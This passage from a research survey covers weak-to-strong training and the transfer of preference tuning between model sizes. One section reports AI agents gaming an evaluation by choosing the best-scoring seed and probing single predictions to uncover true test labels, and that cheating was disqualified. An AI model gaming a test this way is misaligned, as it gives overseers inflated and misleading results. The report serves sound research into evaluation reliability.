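One way to reduce copied errors is to discard the labels most likely to be wrong. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train a small network to read the teacher's internal activations and predict whether each of its labels is correct. Training this network requires some true labels, but they can come from a different dataset with the same kind of question. The student learns only from the labels with the highest predicted reliability. In the general-knowledge example, the 14B student reached 86.0% with ordinary weak labels and 87.1% with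 the filtered ones, about the same as with true labels.

The researchers tested the method on general knowledge, mathematics and chess, where a label is clearly right or wrong. Preferences would be a harder test, because the filter would have to learn from people's inconsistent choices.

#### Methods found by AI agents

The largest reported improvement on preferences comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an Anthropic project from April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. The training comparisons came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test included new comparisons from these datasets and others from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

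Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings, and after five days and about $18,000 in computing costs, they had reached a PGR of 0.97.

Even one of the simpler methods did well, with a PGR of 0.68. It trains the student first on the half of the labels with the highest teacher confidence, then on all of them at half the learning rate.

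A more elaborate method reached 0.93 by relying heavily on the student's own sense of which answer is better. It has three main stages:

1. It shows the student each pair of answers in both orders and trains a simple classifier on the student's internal activations, without labels. The classifier looks for a pattern that gives a clear verdict and prefers the same answer in either order. Such a pattern separates the answers into two groups but can't tell which group is better, so the method picks the direction that agrees with most of the teacher's labels.
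2. It trains the student on the teacher's labels, with much more weight on those that match the classifier's verdict.
3. It makes small random changes to the student's adjustable parameters and moves towards the changes that make its verdicts more confident and consistent.

For the last stage, let p be the probability that the student gives to the first answer in the original order, and let q be the probability it gives to whichever answer comes first after the swap. The score for a pair is

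(1 − |p − (1 − q)|) · |2p − 1|.

The first factor measures consistency and the second measures confidence. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, the student prefers the same answer both times and scores 0.8. If both are 0.9, it prefers whichever answer comes first and scores 0.16. The method combines 16 students trained this way.

However, a student can be consistent and still wrong, for example by always preferring the longer answer. The teacher's labels offer some protection against this through the first two stages, but less if the teacher has the same bias. The method also relies so heavily on the student that the result may reflect the larger model's own preferences more than the smaller one's. This is useful when the aim is accuracy, but less so when a developer wants to preserve a particular set of preferences.

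Another method corrects the teacher's labels before training on them and reaches a PGR of 0.78. It prompts the untrained student to pick the better answer, using several wordings and showing the answers in both orders. It then estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of comparison and combines the two models' judgements with Bayes' rule.

Suppose the teacher prefers answer A and is right 70% of the time on similar pairs, but the student gives A only a 20% chance of being better. The corrected probability for A is

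0.7 · 0.2 / (0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.8) ≈ 0.37,

so the new label favours B. After training on the corrected labels, the student's predictions should be better than its first opinions, and the method uses them to correct the labels again.

#### How well the new methods transfer

The agents could score their predictions against the test set as often as they liked, so 0.97 is an optimistic figure. Some tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed single predictions and checked whether the PGR rose, which revealed the true labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team disqualified the cheating it detected. But even honest submissions would lead the agents towards methods that happened to suit this test set.

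Tests on other tasks are therefore more informative. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to checking mathematical answers and computer code, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code result was still about twice the best from human tuning. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It depended on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker for code.

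Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and comparisons of how helpful answers were. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model had only weak preferences between the answers, so it could contribute little to the correction. In the example above, a student that gives A a 50% chance leaves the corrected probability at 0.7, the value the teacher's label implied.

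The team suspects that it failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because it asked the model only for an immediate choice between A and B. Letting the model reason first might produce stronger preferences. For now, the best evidence for near-complete recovery on preferences comes from one pair of small models.

### When the preference data change

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests whether larger models trained on a smaller model's judgements can judge unfamiliar kinds of comparison. It uses six public datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A 1B Llama model or a 1.7B Qwen model taught an 8B student from the same family. Each student learned from one dataset and then judged comparisons from the other two datasets in the same category without further training.

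High accuracy on the source dataset often did not carry over to other datasets. The table shows the accuracy of the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. The anchored student received an extra form of training meant to improve transfer.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, 1B | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
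| Student, anchored | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| 8B model with true labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |

The ordinary student was correct about three-quarters of the time on HelpSteer3 but not much more often than chance on Anthropic Helpful. The datasets differ in many ways. For example, preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different rules.

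Ordinary students beat their teachers in 22 of the study's 24 such transfers. On average, though, the students scored 6.4 points lower than 8B models trained on true labels from the new dataset. Replacing the weak labels with true labels from the source dataset would have closed only about 1.2 points of that gap. The other 5.2 points came from moving between datasets, which also affects reward models trained entirely on human choices.

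#### Anchoring the student

The researchers suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset overwrites general knowledge that the student gained in pretraining. Their method, ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training. It compares the student's last-layer activations with the copy's for every token of each answer, and adds the average squared difference to the loss with a small weight. The student can still learn from the labels, but the added term penalizes it for moving its representations far from where they started. This made training about 14% slower in a representative run, and the finished reward model needs no extra compute to run.

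Anchored students did at least as well as ordinary ones on the source dataset in all 12 settings, and better in 17 of the 24 transfers. Anchoring reduced the average loss due to weak labels from about 1.2 points to 0.2. It also helped when the reward models had to pick the best of four answers from UltraFeedback. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 picked correctly 48.9% of the time with anchoring and 45.2% without it, compared with 25% for random choice.

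Anchoring failed when the Qwen student was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where it scored 2.6 points below its small teacher. Changing the strength or location of the anchor did not fix this. The 8B Qwen model trained on true HelpSteer3 labels also scored below the small teacher there, so the teacher's labels were probably not the cause.

#### A PGR of 1,537.5%

In the same study, one result shows that PGR can be misleadingly high when the teacher and the ceiling model have similar scores. A Qwen student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, with the extra confidence loss had a PGR of 1,537.5%. The teacher scored 87.97%, the student 89.20% and the ceiling model 88.05%, so the student's gain of 1.23 points was divided by a gap of only 0.08 points.

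The test set has 1,222 comparisons, so a gap of 0.08 points is a single comparison. Accuracy varied far more than that between training runs, with a standard deviation above 0.4 points for both the teacher and the ceiling model. If the ceiling model had got two fewer comparisons right, the same student's PGR would have been about −1,500%. On the Anthropic Harmless comparisons, this student was 0.39 points less accurate than its teacher.

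Performance gap recovered (PGR) is informative only when the gap in accuracy between the teacher and the ceiling is much larger than the measurement noise. Reports of weak-to-strong training should therefore give the accuracies of the teacher, the student and the ceiling model as well as the PGR. Small gaps may be common with preference data, because disagreement between people limits how accurate a reward model can be.

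#### Confident errors

A student can be more accurate than its teacher overall and still make confident mistakes where the teacher was unsure. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of a student's errors that are of this kind. With a threshold of 0.1, for instance, it would count a case where the student gives the truly better answer less than a 40% chance while the teacher gives it between 40% and 60%. The paper calls this "blind-spot deception", although the measure can't detect intent to deceive.

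Four combinations of training methods were tested on two preference datasets. Of the statistics examined, the variance of the student's predictions was most strongly associated with the student's confident errors on comparisons where the teacher was unsure. A developer could treat high variance as a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which judgements are wrong. The teacher's judgements don't show this either, because the teacher was unsure about those comparisons. If a developer can afford only a few human labels, the comparisons where the student is confident and the teacher is not are good ones to label.

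## Carrying a small model's preference tuning over to a larger model

A developer can compare a small model before and after preference tuning, then shift a larger model in the same direction, instead of training the larger model on the small model's labels. This doesn't require a separate reward model. Style and instruction-following carry over well, but the strongest recent results come from problems with checkable answers, and human preferences are harder to carry over.

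### Reading a reward out of a tuned model

Written as a formula, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) does the rescaling. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when comparing those answers. This avoids having to calculate Z(x), which would mean summing over every possible answer. The remaining term is the implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of the tuned model to the untuned one.

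A developer can now use the small pair's implicit reward to tune a large model. Putting it into the first formula, with the same β and the large model as the reference, gives

new large model ∝ large model × (small tuned model / small untuned model),

where each term is a probability for the same text and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to one. The β cancels.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, A and B. Tuning changed the small model's probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so the ratios of tuned to untuned probability are 1.6 and 0.4. The large model starts at 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. Multiplying these by the ratios gives 0.48 and 0.28, which rescale to about 0.63 and 0.37. The odds of A become four times higher in both models, but A is still less likely in the large model than in the small tuned one because it started with a lower probability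 there. A developer can strengthen the effect by raising the ratios to a power. Squaring them would bring A to about 0.87 in the large model.

The derivation assumes that tuning found the best policy for some reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that this assumption always holds, because any tuned model is the best policy for the reward defined by its own log-ratio. But that reward includes everything that tuning changed. If the small model also learned a chat format or a habit of writing long answers, those carry over to the larger model along with the preference.

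### Steering the large model as it writes

Mitchell and colleagues called their method emulated fine-tuning. The formula above applies to whole answers, and there are too many possible answers to enumerate, so they applied it one token at a time and rescaled the probabilities at each step. Each token takes one run of the large untuned model and one of each version of the small model, tuned and untuned. They tested three model families (Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon) on 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining the two small models with the large untuned one closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Helpfulness improved less and depended more on the size of the model that was tuned.

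Only the Llama 2 chat models in this test had learned from human preferences. The other tuned models were trained to imitate conversations with chatbots. In a smaller experiment that better isolates human preferences, Mitchell and colleagues tuned two 7B models directly on Anthropic's human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and mixed their implicit rewards in different proportions. The mixtures gave a better trade-off between the two goals when applied to a 70B model than they did at 7B. This shows that the larger model contributed to the improvement, but the experiment did not compare the results with a 70B model tuned directly on the same data.

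Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula under the name proxy-tuning and do make that kind of comparison. They steered untuned Llama 2 models with the 7B pair and compared them with Meta's own chat models of the same size, which had learned from both example answers and human preferences. These are the results at 70B:

| Test | 7B, tuned | 70B, untuned | 70B, proxy-tuned | 70B, tuned directly |
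| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaFarm (open-ended requests), win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Liu and colleagues report that, averaged over tests including one for toxic language, proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, and 91% at 13B. These figures look high because the untuned model barely follows instructions, so almost any tuning helps it. The small tuned model is a fairer starting point, since a developer who has it could simply use it. From there, proxy-tuning closes about 70% of the remaining gap on AlpacaFarm, but only 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

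One exception is TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, on which the proxy-tuned model beat the directly tuned one. Its answers were truthful 6.5 percentage points more often and informative 1 point less often. Direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge, and Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged avoids this.

Their analysis of individual tokens helps explain the pattern. In a 13B model's mathematics answers, proxy-tuning raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 when the model was setting up a calculation, but only 0.056 when it was writing the result. On TruthfulQA, the words whose probability rose most belonged to phrases such as "is a common myth". So the ratio seems to transfer mainly a way of answering, while the facts come from the large model.

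Transferring a new skill worked less well. When the small model had extra training on code, which involves no preferences, the steered 70B model scored 70.7 on one programming test. The small model alone scored 68.9, and a 70B model with the same extra training scored 89.2. On a second test, the steered model scored lower than the small one.

### Different vocabularies and search

Both methods multiply probabilities token by token, so the small pair and the large model must split text into the same tokens, which rules out many combinations of model families. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this restriction by using the small pair to score pieces of text. The large model writes several short continuations of an answer. The small pair then computes the log-ratio of each answer so far, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones and extends them. Best-of-n sampling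 is the special case in which each continuation runs to the end of the answer. The developer only has to sample from the large model, so this also works with models available only through a company's service.

In controlled tests, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on synthetic preferences generated by a gold reward model, then used it to steer models of up to 8 billion parameters. On summaries, search clearly beat best-of-n and emulated fine-tuning and nearly matched direct tuning. Steering early and often helped. With 16 samples per step, a Llama 2 7B model reached a gold score of 1.65 when the search kept eight partial summaries and 1.35 when it kept only one. Emulated fine-tuning with a well-chosen strength did better than search at making film reviews more positive, where changing single words is often enough.

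A harder test used two 7B pairs that other groups had released, Zephyr and Tulu, to steer large models that had already learned to follow instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compared the answers with its own on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr alone won only about 10% of these comparisons, yet it improved much stronger models:

| Steered model | Before | With Zephyr's guidance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2, 70B | 16.2% | 19.1% |
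| Llama 3, 8B | 22.9% | 27.2% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 34.4% | 37.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.0% | 20.1% |

Gains of three or four points are modest next to those of proxy-tuning, probably because these models already had the easy improvements. Emulated fine-tuning and best-of-n brought little or no gain here. Both small pairs learned from preferences based on GPT-4's ratings of answers, so a judge from the same family may favour what they learned. The experiment is good evidence that a weak pair can improve a stronger model, but it is less convincing on whether people would notice the improvement.

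### Training the large model on the ratio

Steering has a running cost, since the developer must keep the small pair loaded and consult it for every answer. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, instead train the large model once, so that its own log-ratio imitates the small pair's. For each answer in a dataset, the loss is

[γ · log(π(y | x) / π_L(y | x)) − log(π_S′(y | x) / π_S(y | x))]² / length of y.

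Here π is the large model in training and π_L is its starting point, while π_S and π_S′ are the small model before and after tuning. The dataset needs only one answer per prompt, with no record of which answer someone preferred. Even rejected answers work, because the preference signal comes from the two small models.

The number γ sets the strength of the transfer. At γ = 1, the large model's target log-ratio is the same as the small pair's, and at γ = 0.1 it is ten times as large. In the two-token example, reaching the γ = 0.1 target would multiply the odds of A by more than a million instead of by four, although training may leave the model far from that target.

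Zhu and colleagues tuned a 1.5B Qwen2 model with direct preference optimization (DPO) and transferred the change to a 7B one. For comparison, they also tuned the 7B model with DPO on the same data. The table gives the scores of the instruction-tuned 7B model:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | 39.7 | 7.19 |
| DPO | 32.1 | 39.3 | 7.26 |
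| Transfer from the 1.5B pair | 47.0 | 49.6 | 7.33 |

The small model had improved only from 2.4 to 4.0 on Arena-Hard. The large model's average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.5 to 66.6, so the transfer did not reduce its general ability.

An AI model supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the source of this experiment's preferences, and AI models also judged the three benchmarks. DPO was a weak baseline that barely changed the 7B model's scores, perhaps because Qwen's developers had already used similar data. The choice of γ may explain some of the amplification, since a small γ sets a larger target change than the one the small model made, but Zhu and colleagues do not explain the effect. It is especially puzzling that a 0.5B model that gained nothing measurable from DPO still raised the 7B model's Arena-Hard score to 45.0. Either the small model had learned a useful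 preference that it was too weak to act on, or something other than the preference caused part of the gain.

A separate dialogue experiment used Anthropic's human comparisons, with GPT-4o mini judging the answers. The 7B model trained on the small pair's ratio won more often than one tuned with DPO, even though Zhu and colleagues had tried five strengths of the DPO penalty. This is the most direct evidence that a preference learned from people can be transferred from a small model to a larger one through the ratio alone, but it covers only one pair of sizes from one family.

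The transfer also seems to work better once the large model has learned to follow instructions. When Zhu and colleagues took the whole difference between the untuned 1.5B model and its released instruction-tuned version and applied it to the untuned 7B model, that model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7 to 9.3.

### Checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning often doesn't need preferences because a program can check whether an answer is right and reward it accordingly. This training takes a lot of compute for large models because they must generate many long solutions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) run this training on a 1.5B model and transfer the result to a larger one.

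In ordinary on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own answers and is trained to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token. If the teacher is weaker than the student, this makes the student worse. Feng and colleagues keep the student's own answers but replace the teacher's probabilities with the log-ratio of a small model's token probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. They compute this log-ratio at each position for the student's most likely tokens. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive log-ratio and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, while a KL penalty keeps the student close to its own starting point.

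The small model had improved from 28.5% to 51.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A 7B model from the same series already scored 56.7%. Ordinary distillation from the 1.5B model lowered this to about 50%, but the ratio raised it:

| Student | AIME 2024, before | After | AIME 2025, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill, 7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
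| Qwen3, 4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

Transferring the change from the small model also took about half as much compute as training the 7B model directly. On 32 GPUs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for the 1.5B model and 320 hours for the 7B one. The transfer added about four hours on eight GPUs. For the same number of steps, the transfer produced a better 7B model than direct training did, though a longer direct run might match it.

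A separate team got a similar result the same month. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how reinforcement learning changed a 4B model's scores, added that change to an 8B model's scores, and trained the 8B model towards the sum. The 8B model's average on four mathematics competitions rose from 17.0 to 51.8, compared with 46.5 for ordinary distillation and 48.8 for the 4B source model. In programming, it reached 60.9, above ordinary distillation (58.7) but slightly below the source model (61.5).

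These experiments show that a small model's improvement can be useful to a stronger one, but not that human preferences transfer equally well. A solution's correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a program that checks final answers makes few errors, so the small model learns from a nearly clean signal. A model tuned on preferences instead learns from people's inconsistent choices, or from a reward model that may overrate length or flattery. The ratio then contains those errors, which an AIME score would not reveal, and any method that strengthens the ratio strengthens them too.

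### From a large model to a small one

The same algebra works in the other direction. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that ordinary on-policy distillation is a form of reinforcement learning in which the implicit reward and the KL penalty have equal weight. They then give the reward a weight λ of its own, which changes the student's target to

log(target) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) · log(teacher / reference),

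up to a constant. At λ = 1 the student copies the teacher. Above 1, it goes further in the direction from the reference model to the teacher. If the reference gives token A 50% and the teacher gives it 80%, a λ of 1.25 sets the target at 85%.

With a 30B Qwen3 teacher, this helped both of the smaller students. The figures are averages over four mathematics competitions, on which the teacher scored 59.7:

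| Student | Before | Imitating written answers | Ordinary distillation | λ = 1.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7B | 8.8 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 25.4 |
| 4B | 15.4 | 35.1 | 42.6 | 45.3 |

The simplest reference model is the untuned student, but the ratio of a large teacher to a small student also includes every difference in knowledge between them. Using the teacher's checkpoint from before reinforcement learning isolates what that training changed. This improved the results further in a test with a 4B teacher and a 1.7B student. However, it requires access to the earlier checkpoint, which companies often don't release.

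In trials with a teacher and student of equal size, raising λ to 1.5 made training unstable and lowered accuracy. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the student exploiting tokens with excessively large log-ratios, which is overoptimisation of an implicit reward. Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose. These experiments, too, used problems with checkable answers.

Developers may want large-to-small transfer for stability as well as quality. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that converts page images into text. Its developers found that direct reinforcement learning made their 0.8B model drift further from its starting point and handle tables less reliably than the 4B model did, so they trained the 4B model with reinforcement learning and distilled it into the 0.8B model.

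### Text the small pair has rarely seen

A ratio between two tiny probabilities can be large without meaning much. Suppose tuning raised a token's probability in the small model from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. The small model almost never writes this token, so the tenfold change is probably a side effect of other things it learned. If a large model gives the token a 20% chance, and the ratios for the other tokens are near 1, the transfer raises that chance to about 71%.

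*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) states the condition generally for flow models, another kind of generative model. The ratio of the two small models' probabilities is informative only where both assign non-negligible probability. Elsewhere, it depends on how the networks happen to extrapolate. A better large model may write more text that the small models would not.

Feng and colleagues saw signs of this during training. After 40 steps, a 1.7B student averaged 48.8% on the two AIME competitions when trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6% when trained on answers of up to 6,000. They suspect that the later parts of long answers were unfamiliar to the small pair. A higher transferred reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy, and the best KL penalty strength differed between pairs of models, so they adjust the penalty continually during training.

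The problem may be milder in ordinary conversation. Mitchell and colleagues tried a filter that left the small tuned model's probabilities unadjusted for its least likely tokens. A light filter reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter filters increased them.

### Errors that come with the preference

Subtracting the untuned small model cancels whatever it shares with the tuned one, including habits that tuning didn't change. Feng and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both argue that this removes the small model's limitations. But tuning also teaches a small model to work around its own weaknesses, and those workarounds remain in the ratio.

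For an unfinished answer, the ratio of the probabilities that an ideally tuned small model and the untuned one assign to it is proportional to the average of e^(r/β) over all the ways the untuned model might finish it. Zhou and colleagues use this property to judge partial answers, but the large model might finish the same answer differently.

Suppose a model can either attempt a calculation or reply "I don't know". A correct result earns a reward of 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0, and β is 1. If the small model gets the calculation right 10% of the time, the average of exp(reward/β) for attempting it is 0.1 · e + 0.9 / e, or about 0.60, compared with 1 for "I don't know". Tuning therefore makes the small model attempt the calculation less often. For a large model that succeeds 90% of the time, the average for attempting it is about 2.48, so tuning should make it attempt the calculation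 more often. Reweighting the large model's first token with the small pair's ratio has the opposite effect.

The ratio for a complete answer doesn't have this problem, because nothing is left to finish, and a correct calculation still scores higher than an admission. Methods that adjust each token separately are therefore more prone to this error than those that score whole answers. Direct On-Policy Distillation is prone to it because it credits each token only with its own log-ratio, not those of later tokens. Best-of-n with the small pair's log-ratio would avoid the error, but it would lose the early steering that helped so much with summaries.

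### Implicit and explicit reward models

Whole-answer scores are only as good as the small pair's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that a model too weak to write good answers can still recognise them, even when its reward comes from the probabilities it assigns to answers. Tuning can give every correct answer a higher implicit reward than every wrong one, by a margin δ, while making correct answers at most e^(δ/β) times more likely overall. Correct answers that were extremely unlikely before tuning can therefore remain so.

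In one experiment, a 1B model learned to recognise closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Its implicit reward picked the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model built from the same language model. However, the tuned model could not write any valid routes itself. This result is encouraging for transfer because larger models may be able to write the answers that a small model can only recognise.

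Several earlier studies, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), found that implicit reward models were less accurate than explicit ones on new data. To find out why, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit models tended to do worse on new comparisons from the same dataset and on answers that the researchers had paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both kinds, the implicit models did as well or better.

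This appears to happen because an explicit reward model scores its internal representation of an answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward instead adds up log-ratios for particular tokens, so training can raise the reward of one answer while leaving a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lowering it.

A larger model will often make the same point as a smaller one in different words, so reuse across sizes may resemble the paraphrase test more than the test on new subjects. Razin and colleagues did not vary the size of the model that wrote the answers, so this question remains open. A developer who still has the comparisons can train an explicit reward model from the same small language model, then test both it and the ratio on answers written by the large model. A developer who has only the two checkpoints has to use the ratio.

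## Reusing the comparisons themselves

Comparisons can outlast every model trained on them, and a developer can use them with a new model of any size or tokenizer. But the compared answers usually come from an older or smaller model, and the effect of this varies a lot between experiments. Pairs of answers from weak models have improved stronger ones, while in other tests a model gained three times as much from fresh pairs of its own answers as from reused pairs.

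### Coverage

A comparison gives information mainly about answers similar to the two compared. Suppose a prompt asks how long a train takes to travel 150 km at 60 km/h. An old model gave two answers, "2 hours" (it divided and dropped the remainder) and "9,000 hours" (it multiplied), and the labeller preferred the first. The new model always says 2.5 hours, and its answers differ only in whether they show the working or mention that real trains stop at stations. The old comparison gives no information about whether the labeller would prefer an answer that includes either of these.

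A reward model trained on thousands of such pairs could be excellent at spotting bad arithmetic but have little basis for ranking two correct answers.

Such pairs have poor coverage, because they contain few answers like the new policy's. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) estimates the cost of poor coverage. If every compared answer comes from the starting policy, any learning method needs a number of comparisons on the order of at least

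C / ε²

to bring its error down to ε, where C is larger when the starting policy covers the target policy badly. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons. A policy that writes new answers after each update does far better. With large enough batches, each update moves it closer to the target, so the next batch has better coverage and the next error is smaller.

Comparisons with poor coverage can still be useful, at least when the larger model wrote the answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained an early Anthropic assistant and collected almost all their comparisons on answers from 52-billion-parameter models. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved, although their training was less stable.

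### Learning from two weak answers

Comparisons between a small model's answers may still help train a larger model, although this direction looks less promising because the larger model already writes better answers than the ones in the data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a pair can improve a model even if neither answer is as good as the model's own, provided that the preferred answer is better than the other in some informative way.

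Their simplest test uses the number of bold headings in an answer as the measure of its quality. A 3B Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. When the researchers reversed the preference, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers in a pair had the same number of headings, it barely changed.

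The more realistic experiment starts from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The usual preference data for this model come from a pool of models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and GPT-4o judges the answers. The judging alone costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had two small models write the answers, and always labelled the larger model's answer as better. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

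| Preference data | Model that wrote the preferred answers | Tulu after DPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tulu's usual data | several models | 63.0 |

Training on answers from the best pair of weak models worked as well as training on the expensive data. Training helped even when the answers came from a model more than 11 points worse than Tulu. The size rule also labelled pairs better than one might expect, as GPT-4o agreed with it on 80.5% of the pairs from the two larger Qwen models.

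#### Why the difference can teach

Preference training pushes the model towards one answer and away from the other, so errors that both answers share largely cancel. Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. A teacher that is right 70% of the time has a component of 0.59 along the true direction, and one that is right 60% of the time has 0.31. Subtracting the second from the first leaves a component of 0.28 along the true direction, which can still improve a student that is already right 80% of the time.

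The rest of the difference is the teachers' errors. In a space with many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's own, so they do little harm at first. A student that trains for too long learns them, however. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

This argument is weakest in assuming that the errors are random. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so a small model may well make the same mistakes as a large one. The heading experiment shows another limit, since the pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop. No answer in the data had too many headings. This is the coverage problem again, and it would be much harder to notice with a quality less visible than headings.

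#### How far the result holds

Across 21 pairings of Qwen2.5 models, Tulu's results improved as the quality gap between the two answers grew to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Pairing the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B or 14B model made Tulu worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO lowered the probability of both answers, which is harmful when both are much better than Tulu's own.

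Later studies found similar gains on reasoning problems. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model on pairs from a 7B and a 3B model. It did about as well as when trained on correctness-checked pairs of solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. They also sorted a 4B model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and trained the 8B model on pairs of each combination. Every combination raised its mathematics average, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when both answers were wrong or a wrong answer was labelled as better than a right one. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. Some of these small gains could be a general effect of DPO training, although reversed pairs produced no such benefit in Geng and colleagues' experiments.

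In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried three weak pairs on reasoning with an 8B Qwen3 model. Each raised the model's average score, from 72.5 to between 73.3 and 77.2. In most of their pairs, both final answers were wrong. But pairs from two search agents of the same family, trained with different simulated search engines, lowered the model's score on a search benchmark by 1.3 points. The larger agent may have been better in ways that didn't matter for a real search.

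### What else the pairs carry

The difference between two models includes every habit on which they differ. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily a habit can give away the label. If the preferred model shows some feature of style in a share p of its answers and the other model in a share q, then guessing the winner from that feature alone succeeds with probability

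1/2 + |p − q| / 2.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based only on bullet points is right 80% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models doesn't lower that accuracy. In one dataset, a simple classifier using only formatting perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to school mathematics problems.

A policy that learns such shortcuts gets better at telling the two answers in a pair apart without writing better answers. When Curci and colleagues tuned a 1B OLMo 2 model on judged answers from many models, its average on four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. With pairs from two models, the average change was −0.1. Geng and colleagues had found no such disadvantage with a 7B OLMo 2 model, which scored 55.0 with answers from one pair of weak models and 54.8 with the judged data. The two studies used different pairs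 and students of different sizes, so it is unclear which result is typical. Drawing answers from nine models, still without a judge, helped three of four students but didn't close the gap to judged data. A developer choosing among old datasets has some reason to favour those with answers from many models.

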